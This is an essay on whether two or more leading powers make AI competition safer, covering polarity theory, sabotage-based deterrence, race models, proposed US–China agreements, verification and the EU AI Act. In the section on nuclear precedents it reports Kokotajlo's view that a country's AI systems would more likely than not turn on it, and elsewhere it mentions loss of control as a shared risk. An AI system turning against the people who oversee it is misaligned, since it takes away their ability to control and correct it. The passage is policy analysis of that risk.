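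Wayman used much of the same data but studied how large the wars were. He measured the major powers' capabilities about every five years from 1815 to 1965 and called a period "power bipolar" if the two strongest states held more than half of the total. By this measure, power was multipolar 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the major powers' interstate wars began in those periods, a difference too small to mean much. But three-quarters of the wars in the multipolar periods were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those in the bipolar periods were small.

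The results for alliances were less consistent. In the twentieth century, a shift towards looser alliances tended to be followed by less war over the next five years (a correlation of −0.56), but in the nineteenth, looser alliances tended to be followed by more war. Wayman suspects that governments which saw war coming left their blocs to keep their options open, so hostility caused both the looser alliances and the wars. No correlation in the study explained as much as half the variation in war.

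The answer also depends heavily on definitions. Wayman's measure classifies about two-thirds of the period as bipolar, though Waltz considered the great-power system multipolar until 1945. It tests whether concentrated power limits the size of wars, which is not quite Waltz's claim. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita studied the alliances of all states, not only the major ones, and found that more opportunities for interaction between blocs were associated with more war in the twentieth century. Wayman objects that this method gave a pairing of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 the same weight as NATO. When he compared eight published measures of alliance blocs, some were negatively correlated with each other.

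Mearsheimer counted wars in Europe from 1792 to 1990 under each of his three arrangements. The three wars that engulfed the continent, the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, all took place in periods of unbalanced multipolarity. No two great powers fought each other in Europe under bipolarity, but the only bipolar period in the count is the Cold War.

In that case, nuclear weapons also made war more destructive at almost the same time as the number of powers fell to two. No one can say how the United States and the Soviet Union would have behaved without these weapons. Waltz himself found it hard to believe that bipolarity alone kept the peace, and thought some of the Cold War's crises might have led to war in earlier times.

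Longer historical records offer more cases and seem to favour multipolarity. Motin cites a larger dataset of historical systems in which bipolar systems had a war for survival among the great powers every 31 years on average, and multipolar ones every 85 years. Systems of three powers did worse than either. If the coding is right, two powers were much more dangerous than many for most of history, and the Cold War was an exception that nuclear weapons may explain. But deciding which ancient kingdoms count as great powers takes judgement, and the sources are thin.

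Scholars disagree about how many poles the world has today. In "Back to Bipolarity" (2024), Jennifer Lind compares China with the great powers of the past and finds that it has risen far enough to make the world bipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in "The Myth of Multipolarity" (2023) that the world is still unipolar, largely because of America's lead in technology, though less so than in the 1990s. Motin counts Russia as a third pole because he requires a pole to have a strong army and a nuclear force that could survive an attack, and gives less weight to wealth. He thinks India comes closest to being a fourth and excludes the European Union because it has no army of its own.

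The three counts differ more over which capabilities matter than over how strong each state is. If experts can place the same year in three different categories, a table of wars by category is weak evidence of whether two powers are more stable than many. The mechanisms are a better guide to AI because each can be checked separately.

### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

Waltz's argument that threats are clearer between two powers only partly applies to AI. With two leading AI states, each knows whom to watch but may not know how strong the other is. Sarah Kreps points out in the Perry World House collection that AI progress is hidden in data, private code and company computing clusters, and that there is nothing like a missile count to measure it by. Companies lead the work, and their timetables may differ from their government's, which makes signals harder to read.

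She compares the present to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went from crisis to crisis over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The world was bipolar then, so if the comparison is right, having only one rival doesn't prevent errors caused by not knowing what it can do.

Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives, so reaching it quickly could be safer, provided governments can see one another's progress. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead, and accidents get worse as their systems become more powerful.

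Kreps's argument depends largely on her condition, which may be hard to meet because a government in a close race has every reason to hide how far ahead or behind it is. Brundage's worry also changes Waltz's comparison of errors. Overreacting to a rival in the Cold War meant building too many missiles, but in an AI race it could mean deploying a system that nobody has properly tested, as OpenBrain's committee is tempted to do in *AI 2027*. Overreaction, the error Waltz expected from two powers, might then be the greater evil.

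The economic independence of the two Cold War leaders, which freed them from relying on allies, is the feature that applies least to AI. Neither the United States nor China can make frontier chips at scale from entirely domestic supplies. The United States could discipline Britain and France over Suez because it did not need them, but treating Taiwan that way would risk most of the supply of chips to its own AI companies. For AI, the United States therefore depends on Taiwan somewhat as Germany depended on Austria-Hungary in 1914, although Taiwan is more likely to draw the United States into a war by being attacked than by being reckless.

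New chip factories outside Taiwan could in time give the United States back the freedom it had in 1956. A scenario can use Waltz's argument if this has happened, but not if Taiwan still makes the chips, even when only two states build frontier AI.

Waltz also credited the long peace to nuclear weapons, and their deterrent effect may well survive AI. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AI will not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-protected nuclear force in a single strike, or a perfect defence against such a force. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or keep key systems off any network. If he is right, even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs may matter more, since a government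 that wrongly fears losing its deterrent might still strike first.

AI is a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a source of stability between two powers. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026), from the South African forecasting programme African Futures and Innovation, argues that near-equality between the United States and China is good news, because nuclear restraint came only after the Soviet Union had caught up. But the Soviet Union still had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and both sides drew back.

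The Cold War superpowers held back because each could inflict unbearable damage on the other. Waltz called nuclear weapons absolute because once a state can retaliate after an attack, more weapons add nothing to its security, so it can stop building them. Conventional weapons are relative, because an army's value depends on how it compares with the enemy's. AI in a race looks relative too. A model that is good enough today may be worth little against a rival's next one, and neither side can tell when it has enough. Equality between two AI powers could therefore intensify the race.

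Deutsch and Singer's argument applies best to AI in Wayman's version, which gives a role to states that are nobody's main enemy. These states can host talks on neutral ground, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or propose terms that neither enemy could accept from the other. They also moderate the overall tone of politics. Wayman concluded that the safest arrangement for his own time was two dominant powers with loose, overlapping alliances around them. If that holds for AI, countries with no hope of building a frontier model could still make war less likely by keeping ties to both powers that build them.

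### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that seemed close to gaining sole control of superintelligence would threaten every rival, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if milder measures failed. The prospect of sabotage should deter any state from seeking sole control. The three authors think the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

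The threat works only if rivals can see the attempt coming and reach the project in time. Poor security helps with both. According to Brundage, RAND specialists found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliable defences against the most capable state hackers. Better security would protect models from theft but also make sabotage harder, so it might weaken this kind of deterrence.

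If each state is to deter all the others, two states must maintain two threats between them, three must maintain six, and four must maintain twelve. Extra rivals also create other problems, such as buck-passing. Suppose a single act of sabotage is enough to stop the leader, and each rival would gain four times as much from stopping the leader as it would lose by carrying out the sabotage. A lone rival will act, but two rivals may each hope that the other will do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In its standard solution, each of the two holds back a quarter of the time, so there is about a 6 percent chance that neither acts.

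False alarms are another problem. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the leader is about to break away, and that their mistakes are independent.

| States, including the leader | Threats to maintain | Chance that nobody stops a real attempt | Chance that at least one rival sees a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 6% | 19% |
| 4 | 12 | 12.5% | 27% |

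The figures are invented, but both dangers grow with the number of rivals over a wide range of assumptions. The two dangers partly offset each other, since a rival that leaves real work to others will be slower to act on a false alarm. Sharing intelligence would reduce the number of separate mistakes but could lead all the rivals to make the same mistake.

Extra states also make it harder to know whom to punish for an attack. Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into protecting them, threatening retaliation, and rewarding rivals for leaving them alone. Retaliation depends on identifying the attacker, which is difficult after a cyberattack, an assassination or a fire with no obvious cause. If there are only two AI powers, each will suspect the other. With three, the attacker can hope that the victim blames the wrong state, and a state that wanted its two rivals to fight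 could try to start a conflict between them.

A third power also changes what sabotage achieves. In a two-state race, China gains if it cripples an American project, but if a third competitor is close behind, that competitor might gain the most without doing anything. Motin describes a similar fear about nuclear war, that a state that used up its weapons against one enemy would have too few left to deter another. This fear gives all three states a reason to build more weapons. In AI, it might lead states to keep several projects running in different places, so that no single attack could put them out of the race.

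The case for more parties is that they protect against the failure of one. If only the United States and China deter each other and China then collapses politically or economically, nobody is left to stop an American bid for control. A third state capable of sabotage could stop it. That state might also settle a dispute between the other two about whether a bid was under way, if both trusted its intelligence.

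Such a state could carry out sabotage with hackers, spies or missiles, without building frontier AI itself. Russia has all three, and if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a lead in AI would not let another state safely disarm it. Under the logic of MAIM, the Russia of *AI 2027* could have tried to wreck the leading American model after failing to steal it.

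## Do more parties help or hinder an AI agreement?

Governments that fear each other's AI projects could agree on limits instead of threatening sabotage. Most proposals for such an agreement begin with the United States and China, and the largest group of respondents in the CFR survey expected binding international rules to start with those two countries as well. The proposals differ on how much the two powers need from other countries and what the two would have to offer in return.

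### Why larger groups find it harder to cooperate

States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives three reasons why this becomes a bigger problem as the number of parties grows.

First, with more parties, finding terms that suit everyone takes more time and information, and each government has more trouble predicting the others. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to find a way out, whereas in 1914 it was hard even to work out which governments mattered and what each wanted.

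A larger group is also more likely to include an unreliable member. Some governments care little about the future, and others are too weak at home to keep their promises or to respond when others break theirs.

Oye's third reason is that tit-for-tat works badly in a large group. Two states can each cooperate as long as the other does and retaliate if it cheats, but in a large group retaliation also hurts members that have done nothing wrong. If one of twenty parties to an AI pause resumed training, another could retaliate by resuming too, but that would endanger the eighteen that had kept their word, and some of them might then leave as well.

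Institutions can help governments cooperate. During the Cold War, NATO members and Japan ran a committee called CoCom, which listed the goods that none of them should sell to the Soviet Union. The list made clear what counted as cheating, so members had no reason to retaliate over anything else. But governments have to cooperate to create such an institution in the first place.

A deal among fewer countries is easier to reach and keep, but it usually brings smaller benefits, and outsiders who lose from it may try to undermine it. For some problems, a small group is no use. Two countries can open their markets to each other, but they can't run an embargo alone if a third country sells the same goods. A halt to AI development is like an embargo because any country outside the agreement with enough chips could keep developing it.

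*A Theory of International Co-operation* models cooperation between countries as a prisoners' dilemma with many players, in which each country gains by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. Depending on the problem, full cooperation without outside enforcement may fail with only three countries or hold with 200. But a worldwide treaty can enforce itself only when the gains from cooperation are small. If an AI agreement would prevent a catastrophe, its gains are very large, so this result counts against relying on a worldwide treaty to enforce itself.

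### Why larger groups may worry less about rivals

Governments may also turn down a deal that benefits them because it benefits a rival more. Realists think this fear of relative gains makes cooperation rare. Duncan Snidal replied that this fear generally weakens as the number of states increases, according to *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003). A state with only one rival loses ground whenever that rival gains more than it does. If it has several rivals, refusing a good deal to hold one of them back may leave it behind the others.

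This effect works against Oye's, as a small example shows. Suppose a deal gives China 5 points of benefit and every other party, including the United States, 3 points. The United States subtracts 2 points from the deal's value for each point by which its partners' average gain exceeds its own. If China is its only partner, the gap is 2 points and the deal is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the United States refuses. Adding a third party halves the gap to 1 point and makes the deal worth 3 − 2 = 1.

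Suppose that each party, including the United States, has an independent 10 percent chance of cheating, and that a single breach makes the deal worthless.

| Parties | Value to the United States if all comply | Chance that all comply | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 81% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 59% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 35% | 0.9 |

Here the best size is five. But a breach could end an AI agreement and also give the cheater a lead that nobody could reverse. If the United States lost 5 points from a breach, no group would be worth joining, whatever its size. If better verification then cut each party's chance of cheating to 1 percent, a deal among ten would be worth about 1.8 points and a deal among five about 1.7. In this example, verification quality matters much more than whether there are five parties or ten.

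The benefit of extra parties also depends on averaging the gap over all of them. If Washington cares only about its gap with China, that gap stays at 2 points however many others join, and each new member is another party that might cheat. American officials compare their country's AI mainly with China's, so adding Canada or Japan to a deal would probably do little to reassure them. Mosher also objects to Snidal's conclusion because he thinks it depends on two inaccurate assumptions.

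### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of AI development without an agreement. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

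The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e* more than if the rival had succeeded. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when:

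s = μ / (e × n)

A team's safety level can't go above 1, but below that limit it halves when the number of teams doubles. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

The results change if teams know more. The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. By dropping all its precautions, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability when μ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap when μ is 5.

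| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the danger in only one of these comparisons, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ rises above about 3.8. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners when the second team is close behind, which is more likely with five teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new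 teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other.

A team in this model can be a company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would count as three teams, so a race between the United States and China already has more than two. A government would reduce the number of teams by merging its country's AI laboratories, and a third country would add to it only by building frontier AI itself. The model therefore gives no reason to fear a country that only supplies chips, hosts talks or inspects data centres.

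Information increases the danger in the model, where teams use it only to decide how much risk to take. Parties to an agreement can also use it to catch cheats, so the finding doesn't necessarily count against agreements based on inspection. But a partial agreement that revealed each side's progress without limiting it might still increase the danger.

### Simulated races

RAND's game theory gives less reason than Oye's to expect two powers to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as the two main players. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a game played once, each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and possible pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes competition worse.

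The effect of repetition is surprising, since Oye found that repeating a prisoners' dilemma usually helps because a player who cheats today loses cooperation tomorrow. One possible explanation is that an AI race may have a final round. A state that expects a breakthrough to make it dominant has little to fear from later retaliation. In Root's last version, shared risks such as misuse and loss of control build up over time and could lead both countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. The models have only two main players, so they can't show whether a third country would help those two cooperate.

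Human players have tried something similar in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game had at least four sides, which could be governments or technology companies. The governments it names are the United States and China, and the companies are American or Chinese, such as Microsoft and Baidu.

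The players tended to form two blocs, with companies siding with their home governments. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying it. Cooperation was hard and usually happened only after a government stepped in, by nationalising companies in China or forming partnerships with them in the United States. Government intervention also left fewer independent teams, as Armstrong and colleagues had advised. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down.

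Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Taiwan often came up in the games, but it didn't decide the result, and losing its chips slowed AI progress without stopping it. These lessons are the recollections of the three people who ran the games. They describe no third government among the players, and a company based in California has much less freedom to choose a side than India does, so the games are also weak evidence that all countries would fall into two blocs.

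### Plan A and the countries it needs

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed scenario yet of a deal between two powers. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an introduction by one of the writers of *AI 2027*, explains how the deal would work:

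1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find the existing chips, using sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres.
3. They move nearly all of these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities in step, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

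By the plan's estimate, the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous breakthrough. In their summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

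At first, other countries' chip companies must sell only to licensed customers, and their governments must let inspectors in. Astral Codex Ten expects little resistance, because the companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Later, the other countries become observers with almost no vote. In return for following the rules, they receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Astral Codex Ten regards this as a nice but not strictly necessary gesture, since no other country can do much with AI.

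However, a country could weaken the agreement even if it did little with AI itself. If governments outside the United States and China kept inspectors away from their share of AI compute, about 18 percent by Epoch AI's estimate, the unmonitored share of chips could be about twelve times the 1.5 percent in the plan. Sales records might still show where those chips were, but not what they were used for. Rodriguez and Cox give these countries a larger role in their summary, where the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each would regulate its own companies, and all could check on one another.

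#### Data centres as hostages

Plan A lets the world keep building chips and data centres, so if the deal collapsed in 2040, the race would restart with much more compute than before. To prevent this, each side places its data centres where the other can destroy them. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres are in Canada, and their chips depend on messages from the United States in the same way.

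The two host countries, Canada and Mongolia, would accept sites that a foreign power had promised to destroy in a crisis. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so Washington would also depend on one of them to reach its own data centres. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada on the grounds that it is a soft target for the United States. Zvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem as long as the economics work.

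The arrangement becomes much more difficult with a third AI power. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States could no longer destroy all of them without Chinese help. It would have to trust its main rival to act, and China and Europe might instead break the deal together. Putting every European site within reach of both powers would solve this, but then either power could destroy them all because of a false alarm.

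A third power is likely to emerge if the plan works, because one of its aims is to let other countries and companies catch up. Forethought lists the plan's assumed shares of the world's compute in 2040 and the shares that would survive if every exposed data centre were destroyed.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| After the exposed data centres are destroyed | 80% | 8% | 12% |

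Counting the rest of the world as a single country gives an effective number of powers of 2.7 in the first row and 1.5 in the second. Plan A would therefore create additional powers, which its main safeguard handles badly.

Forethought doubts that even two powers would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but in Plan A it could also deter a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy that country's data centres in return. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, since the exchange would cut its compute from about half of America's to a tenth. Countries might also have little time to decide. Forethought calculates from the plan's assumptions that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could run about 600 times faster in 2040 than in 2030, taking perhaps a day instead of a year. Forethought leans towards halting construction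 of data centres and chip factories first, so that there is less compute to destroy.

#### Odds and objections

The plan's writers don't expect the world to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the writers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a range of 3 to 15 percent from individual authors, and their estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The ranges may differ partly because Kokotajlo, according to Lawfare, has already revised his estimate. Friedman's figures imply only about a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and it lasts ten years without serious impairment.

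Friedman argues that a shared fear would not be enough to make both sides accept the plan. It offers China access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept America's lead as containment. Friedman also objects to treating Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU as minor complications. They would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology, and Canada and Mongolia, as sovereign countries, could refuse to host the data centres.

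Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, focuses on how the parties would settle disagreements. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban. In general, a practice is banned if most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critique argues that a real agreement should give the parties a procedure to follow before they threaten to wreck each other's economies.

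Adding parties could provide that procedure, but neither power would probably accept it. A council of two can act only when both agree. If a third member joins and the majority decides, any two can outvote the other, so the newcomer has as much voting power as the United States even if it has no AI industry. Washington would not want to be outvoted by China and a country that depends on Chinese trade, and Beijing would not want to be outvoted by the United States and one of its allies. A member of the team behind the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that openness combined with the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation.

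### MIRI's coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a stricter agreement and gives other countries' participation more weight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban, possibly for decades, any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

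Scher and colleagues explain why the United States and China can't halt AI development by themselves. If only the United States stopped, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Third countries therefore matter more the longer a halt has to last. For example, a country three years behind would hardly affect a one-year pause but could defeat a twenty-year ban.

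Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other state by using their influence and offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refuse could face economic sanctions. The council could later admit states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small because every extra member makes the rules harder to change.

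Under this design, almost all countries must obey the agreement, because one rival project could defeat its purpose. Only a few run it, which limits the bargaining difficulties that Oye described. The weakness is that countries outside the council have to accept rules they didn't write. The Netherlands, home of ASML, might demand a seat before agreeing to anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

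### Two precedents

Earlier arms agreements have followed both routes. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 included five powers from the start and set unequal limits on their largest warships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan accepted a lower limit partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Oye calls this kind of bargain issue linkage.

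Five parties could agree because they were limiting large warships, which, like AI data centres, are big and easy to count. But the treaty didn't limit the number of smaller warships, so navies built more cruisers, and France refused a limit on submarines. Japan came to resent its lower limit, gave notice in 1934, and left the treaty at the end of 1936. If an AI agreement fixed each country's share of compute, a rising power could come to resent its share and leave too.

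The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is closer to MIRI's design. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on most of the text and then persuaded other countries to join. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they were promised civilian nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, though France and China waited until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed it.

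The treaty has survived these exceptions because a few more nuclear powers did not give any country control of the world. MIRI's researchers believe that a single superintelligence could cause human extinction, and in that case even one exception would be too many. Kokotajlo points to a difference that could make agreement easier. A country's own nuclear weapons are unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks its AI systems more likely than not would under current conditions. If American leaders agreed, they would have reason to limit AI even while ahead.

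The two superpowers also controlled more of what they were restricting than the United States and China do now. Washington and Beijing could pressure Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. But they would need all three to cooperate from the first day to control the chip supply, whereas the nuclear treaty operated for more than twenty years without France.

### Third parties as inspectors and brokers

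Third countries might also make a deal between the two powers easier to keep. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, special hardware in each data centre would record how its chips were used, and a separate data centre that both sides trusted would analyse the records without revealing secrets. A country that neither power controlled would be an obvious host for the trusted data centre. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face much greater political obstacles.

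*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes a broader case for such countries, which it calls technological swing states. These countries, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, have technical skill and useful ties to both powers. Tran argues that because nobody fully understands how large AI models reach their answers, even with complete access to them, governments have to trust tests, audits and certificates, much as they approve drugs after clinical trials without always knowing how the drugs work. When the United States and China can't check each other's claims, a country with respected testing institutions could certify AI systems for both or translate between their rules.

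Neither Plan A nor MIRI's draft relies on this. Both let the two powers do their own checking, and neither power would be likely to accept a Singaporean certificate as proof that its rival had no secret project. Brokers would be more useful when both sides agree on the facts but not on what they mean. In Plan A's dispute over AI that keeps learning, everyone could see what the Chinese company had done, and the question was whether it was safe. A respected panel from other countries could have given both presidents a reason to back down without appearing to give in to each other. Friedman also recommends third-party help with disputes, as part of a gradual approach that begins with narrow promises and limited inspections. Oye similarly suggests dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side can gain much by cheating on any one.

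The main difficulty for third countries is staying acceptable to both powers. Tran's swing states hedge, delay commitments and side with each power on different subjects, so Washington and Beijing may suspect them of trading their judgements for favours. South Korea has the technical skill to inspect AI data centres, but China might not accept it as neutral because it hosts American troops and makes memory chips for American AI companies.

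## Do EU rules bind the leading AI developers?

If the European Union's ordinary laws already governed the companies that build frontier AI, the EU would have a say over the technology without inspecting data centres or brokering deals. This hope rests on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. When companies apply EU rules everywhere, Europe gains some control over how developers make frontier models. The rules can also spread because other governments copy them, but that mostly gives Europe allies with markets of their own.

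### Why a company would follow EU rules everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the effect in 2012 and developed the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). In her theory, the effect depends on foreign companies finding the EU market too large to give up, and on the EU being willing and able to enforce strict rules in it. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving. A bank can shift some of its trading to another country, but a company that wants German customers has to follow the rules for selling to Germans wherever it has its offices. Lastly, making one product for the whole world must cost less than making a separate one for Europe.

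Apple's response to two EU laws shows why the last condition matters. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple switched the iPhone to it worldwide. When a different EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it allowed them in the EU but kept them out in the United States. Making a second version of the hardware is expensive, but the same software can apply different rules depending on the country.

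AI developers face a similar choice. Suppose one makes €4 billion a year in profit from Europe and has to respond to a new EU requirement. The costs below, in billions of euros, are invented.

| EU requirement | Comply everywhere | Comply only in the EU | Leave the EU | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More documentation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | Comply only in the EU |
| Retraining the model to make it safer | 1 | 3 | 4 | Comply everywhere |
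| Three more months of testing before release, during a close race | 6 | 1 | 4 | Release later in the EU |

Only the retraining requirement changes what people outside Europe get.

Analysts disagree about which row best describes the EU's rules. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI is easier to split by market than data handling was. Companies rebuilt their data storage and processing systems to obey the GDPR, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems for other countries, while an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the full documentation only for Europeans. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risks may eventually mean changing the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU's safety measures for frontier models already apply to the model itself, which makes them a worldwide baseline for companies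 that accept them.

Developers can't limit some measures to Europe, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. They can, however, easily set a different release date for Europe.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded that both kinds of spread were likely for parts of the law the EU was then drafting. They thought large US technology firms with "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would be the most likely to apply EU rules everywhere. Nobody can check that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They also wrote before legislators had settled the rules that matter most to frontier developers, which are those for general-purpose models.

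### What the AI Act requires

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. Developers must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building such a model. They also have to test and secure the model, reduce any risks they find, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

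These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can now demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe up to €1.5 billion.

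The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Before it orders a restriction or a recall, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications the Commission proposed in November 2025, left this part of the Act in force. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The delay therefore helps companies that sell or use AI for hiring,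 credit and similar purposes, but does little for the makers of frontier models.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that turns them into specific steps. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to show this some other way.

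The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation, but in 2026 it signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. The list includes no Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models.

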